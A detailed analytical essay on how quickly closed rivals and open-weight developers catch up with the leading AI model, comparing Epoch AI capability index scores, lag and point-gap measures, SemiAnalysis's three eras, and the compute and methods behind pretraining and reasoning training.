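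Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 3.2 months after developers got access to o1, or 3.6 months after OpenAI first released it on 5 December. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come within 0.9 points of o1 a month earlier, so the lag could be as short as 2.3 months if near-ties count as catching up.

**GPT-5.** This is the clearest of the four cases. Gemini 3 Pro's whole interval, from 151.3 to 155.1, lies above GPT-5's score, and no closed rival had come within three points before then. (GPT-5 has no interval because it anchors the scale.)

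### Seventeen changes of model, nine changes of company

In July 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 models that had led the index since GPT-4, beginning with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and the next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, which makes the race between companies sound closer than it was. The September scores also show 17 changes, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. GPT-5, for example, lost the lead after only 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, and no rival company's model passed GPT-5 for another six weeks.

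Grouping the September scores by company gives much longer leads:

| Company | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
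| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September | Claude Fable 5 |

Between the releases of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led for 590 of 635 days (93%), in three spells of roughly six to seven months each. Rivals could match one of OpenAI's models in three to five months and still be behind, because OpenAI had released a better one in the meantime. The length of these spells is therefore a better measure of how long a company can stay ahead than the catch-up lag.

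Google's two short leads also show that a rival can retake the lead quickly without imitating the leader. OpenAI took the lead back from Gemini 2.5 Pro after 22 days with o3, but it had announced o3 three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, so it evidently hadn't built o3 in response.

Claude Fable 5 is the most recent model to take the lead in these scores, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 1 September it had led for longer than any single model since o1. But it is only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, are within 1.5 points of it. This edition predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release two days later.

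### When a few tenths of a point decide the lag

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so the order of closely matched models can change. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have swapped places twice. ProPakistani reported Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, so Fable 5 never appears as a leader in that edition. In September, Fable 5 was ahead again.

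A similar shift affects how many times the lead passed between companies. In the May 2026 edition, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.63 points, enough to lead for two weeks in February and March, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out. By September, Gemini's score had fallen to 154.61, below GPT-5.3 Codex, so Google was no longer counted as leading in those two weeks.

OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, is the most extreme example:

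| Edition of the index | o3's score | First closed rival above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 144.16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 June 2025 version (146.12) | at most 1.6 |
| May 2026 | 147.27 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 (147.43) | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | 147.06 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 (153.06) | 7.1 |

In the September edition, Grok 4 is 0.15 points short of o3, which adds more than four months to the lag. The 7.1-month figure is therefore a poor measure of how far xAI or Google was behind. If a difference this small counts as a tie, the lag is again at most 2.8 months.

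Many of the changes at the top are almost as uncertain. In the September scores, the median new leader beat the old one by two points, but the intervals for most leading models of the reasoning era are three to six points wide. Epoch AI ranks models by their best estimates and acknowledges that several leads would lengthen moderately if only statistically significant changes counted. Allowing for error would therefore give longer leads than the tables here show. It would also give shorter lags, because a follower only has to be level with the leader to have caught up.

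### Leads that a composite score hides

While o1 led the index, Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead of it on software repair, so a programmer choosing a model that winter might well have thought Anthropic was the leader.

The same thing happened in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are within a point of each other on the September index (157.73 and 158.67), but in CAISI's July tests Opus 4.8 was ahead on software repair and GPT-5.5 was far ahead on hacking challenges.

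Epoch AI's indices for particular domains, such as the Cyber ECI, could reveal such leads. But these indices can rest on less evidence than the general index, because a model needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a score, compared with at least four for the general index.

### What is left for openness to explain

Open developers had to reach the same four levels, so their lags can be compared directly with those of closed rivals. These are days from the leading model's release, again using the September scores:

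| Leading model | First closed rival | First open model | Extra days for the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | 497 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 145 |
| o1-preview | 131 | 130 (DeepSeek-R1) | −1 |
| o1 | 98 | 220 (Qwen3-235B, July 2025 reasoning version) | 122 |
| GPT-5 | 103 | 256 (Kimi K2.6) | 153 |

(Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5's score 13 days before Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI's tables don't record whether its weights were open. Counting it would barely change the result.)

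Open models needed about eight to nine months less to match o1 and GPT-5 than they had needed to match GPT-4, and closed rivals also needed about eight months less. The delay between the first closed match and the first open one stayed at four to five months. In these cases, closed rivals shared most of the improvement in the open lag, so the arrival of better open developers can't be the whole explanation.

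o1-preview was an exception, because an open model matched it as quickly as closed rivals did. DeepSeek-R1 came out a day before the version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking that also reached o1-preview's level, and five weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But no open model matched the finished o1 until four months after Google did.

Chinese competition doesn't directly explain the shorter leads either, since Google and Anthropic were the companies that overtook OpenAI. Epoch AI found in an analysis running to December 2025 that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and always by at least four.

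DeepSeek may still have helped closed rivals catch up indirectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out five and nine weeks after DeepSeek published R1 and its methods, so Anthropic and Google may have learned from those methods or hurried their own releases to compete. But Google released its first Flash Thinking model a month before R1, so at least one closed rival had a reasoning model without DeepSeek's help.

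A larger weakness is that the long lag in the pretraining era comes from one model. The index has no scores for models released before 2023, although Epoch AI judges from provisional estimates that none of them is likely to have led for a similarly long time. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large jump, as The Decoder suggests. After Claude 3 Opus matched it, rivals passed each of the next three leaders, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, within 38 to 72 days. Closed laboratories were therefore already catching up quickly in the last months of the pretraining era, before o1-preview came out. But they had smaller gaps to close, because each new leader scored only about one point higher than the last. o1-mini then raised the record by more than six points, and closed rivals took over five months to match it.

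## Comparing the two eras on the same scale

On 1 July 2024, the best open model was 4.7 ECI points behind the best closed one, and closed models had passed its level 15.6 months earlier, which is the lag. By 31 December the point gap had doubled to 9.6, but the lag had fallen to 3.6 months. OpenAI's reasoning models had raised the frontier by nearly 13 points that autumn, so a lag of a few months now meant a much larger difference in capability. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer to the frontier in capability.

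### Converting points into months

Suppose the frontier rises steadily by *v* points a year and a follower is *g* points below it. The frontier was at the follower's level *g*/*v* years ago, so:

lag in months ≈ 12 × g / v

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives values of *v* before and after a break in the trend. From 149 models dated December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI picked the 17 that set a new record and fitted two connected straight lines to them. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and kept the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The second line is 1.85 times as steep as the first, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

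| | Before 8 April 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier's speed, points a year | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 90% interval | 6 to 11 | 13 to 18 |
| Lag for a 7-point gap, at 8 and 15 points a year | 10.5 months | 5.6 months |
| The same, across the interval | 7.6 to 14 months | 4.7 to 6.5 months |

A follower that stayed exactly 7 points behind would have cut its lag almost in half without gaining on the leader at all.

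In Epoch AI's results for early 2026, the average gap of 8 points converts to 6.4 months at 15 points a year, close to the six months Epoch AI found when it didn't count ties as catching up. The headline figure of four months is lower because it counts near-ties. The two-month difference equals 2.5 points at the same rate, which is roughly the largest deficit that still counts as a tie.

### How firm the acceleration is

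Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, and two lines scored better than one in about 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. The ratio between the two speeds is uncertain, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been more gradual than a sharp bend. It found a similar break in METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% around October 2024.

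The April date fits poorly with the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration, because the interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024, before o1-preview came out in September. The method may explain this, since it fits two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. A jump in September could show up as a bend some months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this explanation. It reports that on three of four measures of progress, the best fit came from separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models that didn't have to meet. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then progressed two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

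Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The trend line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, nearly five points above the line for other models, which is at 132.6 on that date. At these rates, a 7-point gap equals 14 months of progress for other models and six months for reasoning models.

### The gap and the lag on the same days

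The September 2026 scores cover both eras on one scale. In this table the lag is the time since a closed model first scored above the best open model, with no allowance for ties:

| Date | Best closed score | Best open model | Point gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | 130.0 | Qwen2-72B, 125.3 | 4.7 | 15.6 |
| 1 September 2024 | 130.0 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 31 December 2024 | 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
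| 1 July 2025 | 147.5 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 142.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 31 December 2025 | 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 1 July 2026 | 162.5 | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Single days can mislead, so these figures are averages over all the days in each period. From 1 January 2024 until o1-preview's release, the gap averaged 5.4 points and the lag averaged 11 or 12 months, depending on whether Mixtral 8x7B counts as having matched GPT-3.5. From then until 1 September 2026, the gap was slightly larger, at 7.1 points, but the lag was about half as long, at 5.4 months.

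The conversion formula works well for both periods. At 6 points a year, 5.4 points takes 10.8 months, and at 14 points a year, 7.1 points takes 6.1 months.

It is much less certain that the point gap grew than that the lag shrank. If the first period starts with GPT-4's release in March 2023, its average gap is 9.1 points, which is larger than the second period's, because open models were so far behind in 2023. Many of the early scores also have intervals seven or more points wide. The scores therefore don't clearly show whether the gap in capability shrank or grew between the eras.

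### A target that stood still

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. The formula gives unrealistic lags when the frontier moves this slowly. It would convert the 8-point gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B to about 25 years.

Open developers were gaining quickly in that period. The gap between GPT-4 and the best open model fell from 16.5 points to 8.2 between March and December 2023. Followers don't seem to have sped up much since. From LLaMA 65B in February 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B, the best open score rose by about 14 points a year, and from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3 it rose at the same rate. On these scores, the main change was that the leaders went from improving more slowly than their followers to improving at about the same speed.

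A plateau can also make the lag change abruptly. On 22 July 2024, the best open model was still just below GPT-4, so the lag was 16.3 months. The next day, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o all at once because their scores were so close, and the lag dropped to 1.1 months. That gain of 3.6 points cut the lag by 15 months, while DeepSeek-R1's gain of 6.6 points over DeepSeek-V3 cut it by only about three.

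The lag averaged 11 or 12 months in 2024, but it was close to that average on few days. It averaged 13 to 15 months before the release of Llama 3.1 405B and about two months afterwards.

Sudden jumps by the leader have the opposite effect. The release of o1-mini, the largest single advance in the record, widened the point gap from 1.0 to 7.7 overnight. The lag that day was still 2.8 months, counted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the time since closed models passed Llama's level hadn't changed.

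### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier and colleagues argue against using a single scale, because each benchmark is useful only for a period: developers work on it until it saturates and then lose interest. Their August 2026 study for SemiAnalysis therefore uses a separate set of tests for each era and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began that era.

They ran most of the tests themselves. In each era, they set the best result on each test to 100, scaled the other models' results to match, and averaged the tests with equal weight.

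| Era | Tests | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | nearly 17, counted from March 2023 |
| Reasoning | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and others | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
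| Agentic | the same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The first era began with a gap of 35.8 points, between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, and the second with a gap of 12.1, between o1 and the original R1. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era and call the pattern "remarkably consistent".

They also describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new method, trains an impressive model and takes the lead, and then the others work out what it did and catch up.

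The researchers chose newer tests for the agentic era to limit memorisation, and they acknowledge that picking one best model at a given moment is subjective.

But three eras are very few observations. In random order, the three intervals would run from longest to shortest one time in six.

The halving also depends on which model starts the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts say the era began with it, although GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on their own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the interval falls by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6.

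The match with GPT-3.5 Turbo comes later here than in other accounts. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, ten points more than it needed to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that some earlier model had already done so. On the ECI, Mixtral 8x7B was level with the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo by December 2023, and Llama 3 70B was more than four points above it by April 2024.

The ECI gives a different pattern for the same closed models:

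| Closed model to match | Months, SemiAnalysis | Months, ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | nearly 17 | 9 to 14 |
| o1-preview | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 7.5 |

On this scale the interval fell between the first two eras and then stopped falling.

Even SemiAnalysis's own scores don't show that open developers worked faster in the second era. Llama 2 70B and R1 each came out four to five months after the closed model in question. From there, open models made up about 2.9 points a month in both eras, so the second gap closed sooner because it was a third of the size. (The two eras use different tests, so the close agreement may be a coincidence.)

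SemiAnalysis sells research, including a financial model of OpenAI and Anthropic that the article advertises. That gives the company a reason to favour a simple and striking trend, but it isn't evidence that the scores are wrong.

### Four readings of the trend

The same record supports at least four accounts of what has happened since 2020, and they lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Expected lag in months | Expected point gap |
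|---|---|---|
| Steady shortening | About half as long for each new method, so 2.5 to 3 months next time | Shrinks, unless the frontier speeds up just as much |
| Cycles | Long or short, depending on how recent the last new method is | Jumps with each new method, then closes |
| Low point at R1 | Stays longer than R1's and may keep growing | Grows |
| No change apart from the frontier's speed | Shortens when the frontier speeds up and lengthens when it slows | Stays at about 7 points |

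**Steady shortening** fits the broad trend from GPT-3 to the present. It also fits Raschka's figures, in which the lag fell from 4.3 months for R1 to 3.1 months for Kimi K3. It fits the ECI after R1 less well, because the ECI lag was 1.1 months on the day R1 came out, counted from o1, and longer on every later date in the table of gaps and lags above.

**Cycles** fit the jump in September 2024 and the catching up that followed. This reading is compatible with steady shortening, and Cloutier and colleagues hold both views. It is hard to refute, because almost any rise in the gap can count as the start of a new cycle. Naming the new method before measuring the gap would make it easier to test. The case is weaker for the agentic era than for o1, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored no higher on the ECI than GPT-5, which was more than three months older.

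**The low point at R1** is the pattern in the study of 17 public and private benchmarks. The ECI agreed until the middle of 2026, with the gap growing from 3.0 points on the day of R1's release to 10.5 in July 2026. METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI reproduces, follow the same pattern on a scale of their own:

| Open model | Time horizon in minutes | First closed model with a longer horizon | Lag in months |
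|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5.2 | GPT-4 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 26.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 42.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 54.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 |

These estimates are rough (R1's interval runs from 13 to 51 minutes), and they stop before 2026. Kimi K3 then halved the gap on the ECI, which suggests the gap has not widened continuously. R1 may have been an unusually quick response to one method.

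The averages before and after o1-preview best fit the hypothesis that only the frontier's speed changed, since the lag halved while the gap stayed within a couple of points. But this assumes that an ECI point means the same thing in 2023 and 2026. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Stretching one end of the scale would change every point gap and speed there, but not the order of the models or the dates on which they overtook each other, so the shorter lag is a more reliable finding than the steady gap.

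This fourth reading also requires a reason for the gap in points to stay constant. Followers might always have a fixed fraction of the leader's resources, which would keep them a fixed number of points behind. If they are instead copying the leader's methods, the time they need to do so should stay constant, and the gap in points should widen when the leader improves faster.

A slowdown at the frontier would help distinguish these explanations. If progress slowed back to 8 points a year, a constant 7-point gap would mean a lag of 10.5 months, while a constant six-month delay would mean a gap of 4 points. The one recorded slowdown favours the copying explanation, because open models came within about a point of the frontier in the summer of 2024.

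## What a follower has to reproduce

To match a leader's model, a follower has to learn that a method works and how to carry it out, obtain the compute and data, train the model and release it. Most of these steps were quicker for early reasoning training than for pretraining, which could explain why lags shortened after 2024. But followers also learned to pretrain far more cheaply over the same period, and reasoning training has become more expensive since DeepSeek-R1.

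### Where the time goes

DeepSeek published figures for both kinds of training, so its two projects show how the steps differ:

| Step | New base model (DeepSeek-V3) | Reasoning training (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that it works | Known since GPT-3, though each leader shows what more scale can buy | o1-preview's scores, September 2024 |
| Learning how | Experiments with architecture and data | Experiments, until R1's paper gave others an outline |
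| Compute | 2.66 million chip-hours | about 0.15 million chip-hours |
| Data | 14.8 trillion tokens of text | Mostly questions with checkable answers |
| Final training | about 55 days | under 12 days of reinforcement learning |
| Release | Testing and a decision to publish | The same |

The V3 figures come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives 3.7 days of training per trillion tokens on 2,048 chips.

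Even if DeepSeek had started training V3 on the day o1-preview came out, the final training runs for V3 and R1 would have taken about 67 of the 130 days before R1's release. Developers spend the rest of the catch-up period on experiments, data, testing and waiting.

A rumour about Anthropic supports this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 165 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent less than a tenth of that time working out the method and the rest turning it into a product.

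DeepSeek used outputs from an R1-series model in V3's post-training, so it must also have had a working reasoning model by 26 December 2024, at least 25 days before it released R1.

A follower can take much longer to learn the leader's methods if the leader reveals little. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its architecture built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute but scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

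### Pretraining got cheaper too

If only reasoning training had spread quickly, followers would still have needed roughly as much pretraining as the leaders. They didn't. These are Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, with its own confidence labels and the ECI scores from its May 2026 table:

| Model | Released | Operations | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |
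| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 129.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | Confident | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March update (open) | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 137.2 |
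| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored four points higher than Llama 3.1 405B five months later, on about a tenth of the compute. (Epoch AI's October 2025 table gives 3.4 × 10^24 operations for V3, which makes no practical difference.)

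A rule of thumb shows where the saving came from:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, so it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate. Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations imply about 15.6 trillion tokens. The two models therefore trained on almost the same amount of text, and V3 took less compute because it used far fewer parameters per token.

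Not all of V3's lead over Llama came from pretraining, since its post-training used outputs from a reasoning model. Qwen2.5-72B is a cleaner comparison. Released 58 days after Llama 3.1 405B, it matched that model with about a fifth of the training compute. It came out a week after o1-preview, too soon to be a response to it.

The most extreme comparison is between GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretraining run of the period, and the March update of DeepSeek-V3. Neither is a reasoning model. The update came out 25 days after GPT-4.5 and scored within about half a point of it, with less than a hundredth of the compute. This shows that pretraining scale alone did little to stop a rival from catching up with OpenAI on these benchmarks. But DeepSeek had also used reinforcement learning on the update, so the comparison doesn't show that it had learned to pretrain a hundred times more efficiently. GPT-4.5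 also wasn't at the frontier on this index, since o1 had scored higher two months earlier.

Compute estimates for closed models need particular care. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores, so using that figure to estimate how much performance a given amount of compute yields would be circular. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on Anthropic's comments about cost and ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

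### The case that reasoning training spreads faster

When reasoning training began, post-training used very little compute. DeepSeek used only 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, less than 0.2% of what it used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual share before reasoning models at about 1%. It estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

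A saving like this helps followers more than leaders if followers can't afford pretraining. It also means a follower can improve a model it already has. Between December 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose 13 points from V3 to V3.2, while its estimated training compute rose only about a quarter. Some of the added compute went to further pretraining, including 944 billion tokens to adapt the model to a way of handling long texts that uses less compute.

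The recipes are also public. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) built a training recipe at Meta almost entirely from techniques that others had published. The formula for rewarding good answers came from the Chinese company MiniMax, and the French company Mistral had already used the same method of keeping chips busy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives the full recipe and reports tests of what each part contributed.

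Automatic checking also makes it possible to run experiments with little compute. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, a training guide from March 2026, trains models with up to 7 billion parameters to plan trips using tools. It starts with 1,198 worked examples from an open DeepSeek model, then applies GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, to about 1,000 practice tasks. Eight attempts per task over five passes make about 40,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The largest model needed only 16 chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2020. Planning trips is a narrow skill, though, and success at this scale doesn't guarantee success on a model a hundred times larger.

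People who change employers take with them knowledge that isn't in papers. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral, for example. But researchers also move towards the laboratories with the most compute, which can pay more. By Epoch AI's figures, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Staff movement probably speeds up the spread of both kinds of training, but it isn't clear that followers benefit more than leaders.

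### The case that this advantage is shrinking

R1 was cheap to train partly because it was an early reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that leading laboratories could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, so the pace couldn't last.

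DeepSeek's post-training compute grew too. R1's reasoning training took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts that model's post-training compute at more than 10% of its pretraining compute. If its pretraining took at least as many chip-hours as V3's, its post-training took over 266,000, more than 50 times as many as V3's post-training a year earlier. That is still much less compute than a new base model needs. Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute may only have doubled in the ten months after R1. DeepSeek itself attributed open models' weak results on hard tasks partly to too little post-training compute, and it thought the gap with closed models was widening.

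Extra compute brings diminishing returns, which should help followers. Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 chip-hours and found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as training compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

- R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute.
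- M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented case with R₀ at 20%, A at 60%, M at 10,000 chip-hours and B at 1, the model reaches 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 47% after 20,000 and 56% after 100,000. If the leader used 100,000 chip-hours, a follower with a fifth of that compute would be only about ten points behind.

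This holds only if both have the same ceiling, and small details of the recipe can change the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues made the model's last layer calculate with more precise numbers, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A follower who missed this detail could never have made up the difference with more compute. MiniMax had published the fix, but a leader may know others that it hasn't published. Some methods also look better than their rivals in small runs and worse in large ones, so small experiments can be misleading. For a stable recipe, however, the researchers could predict the result of a 100,000-hour run from its first half, which makes large runs less risky.

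The ceiling also depends on the base model, so catching up in reasoning training depends partly on pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that in the same experiments, a much larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a likely reason. V3's base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

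Practice tasks may be harder to copy than algorithms. A maths task needs only a question and an answer, but a software-repair task needs a working copy of the program, tools and a test of the result. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 such environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. It also trained separate specialist models in six fields, from mathematics to web search, and used their outputs to train the final model. A follower can therefore build many environments automatically, but this helps less where judging an answer takes an expert. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats proprietary data from human experts as a source of progress separate from better algorithms. A research paper can explain how a leader used such data without including the data. Followers can buy similar data later, and at a discount according to Lambert, but only after someone has made it.

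Leaders also get more feedback from paying users, but it is hard to tell how much this matters. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey about coding tools preferred Google's Gemini, although Google has plenty of chips, researchers and data. Anthropic had more programmers using its models, which may have given it better feedback, but it had also focused on coding for longer.

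Leaders also have a newer advantage in being able to use their best models for research before anyone else has them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month. Globaia, an outside website, summarises a November assessment in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. If the estimate is right, a follower would have to learn faster just to keep the gap in points the same.

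### Can know-how replace ten times the compute?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compensate by using it more efficiently. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers three ways to close such a gap, and whether each helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one.

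Epoch AI expects richer laboratories, if anyone, to have the advantage in inventing better methods, because testing ideas takes compute and OpenAI or Google developed most of the largest innovations, including reasoning models. However, a shortage of compute also pushes laboratories to be efficient, and smaller competitors have produced good ideas, such as DeepSeek's GRPO.

**Copying the leaders' methods** saves research costs, but leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their weights and papers. According to the essay, even a laboratory that instantly understood a new model would also need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. That objection is stronger for pretraining, because a follower that already has a good base model can do the final reasoning run much faster, as DeepSeek did.

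Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising of the three and could make training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times.

The essay concludes that followers probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage and compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule this out. But a follower with far less compute can still trail by a fairly short time. With less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 almost six months later.

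Final training runs are only part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents from two stock-market listings to estimate how much of each company's research compute went on the final runs of released models:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
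| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that a lab wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it pays for a long pretraining run.

If followers could copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai barely does. Excluding the Hailuo video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, though this is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also exclude the experiments behind Hailuo. On this evidence, followers still have to find out a great deal for themselves.

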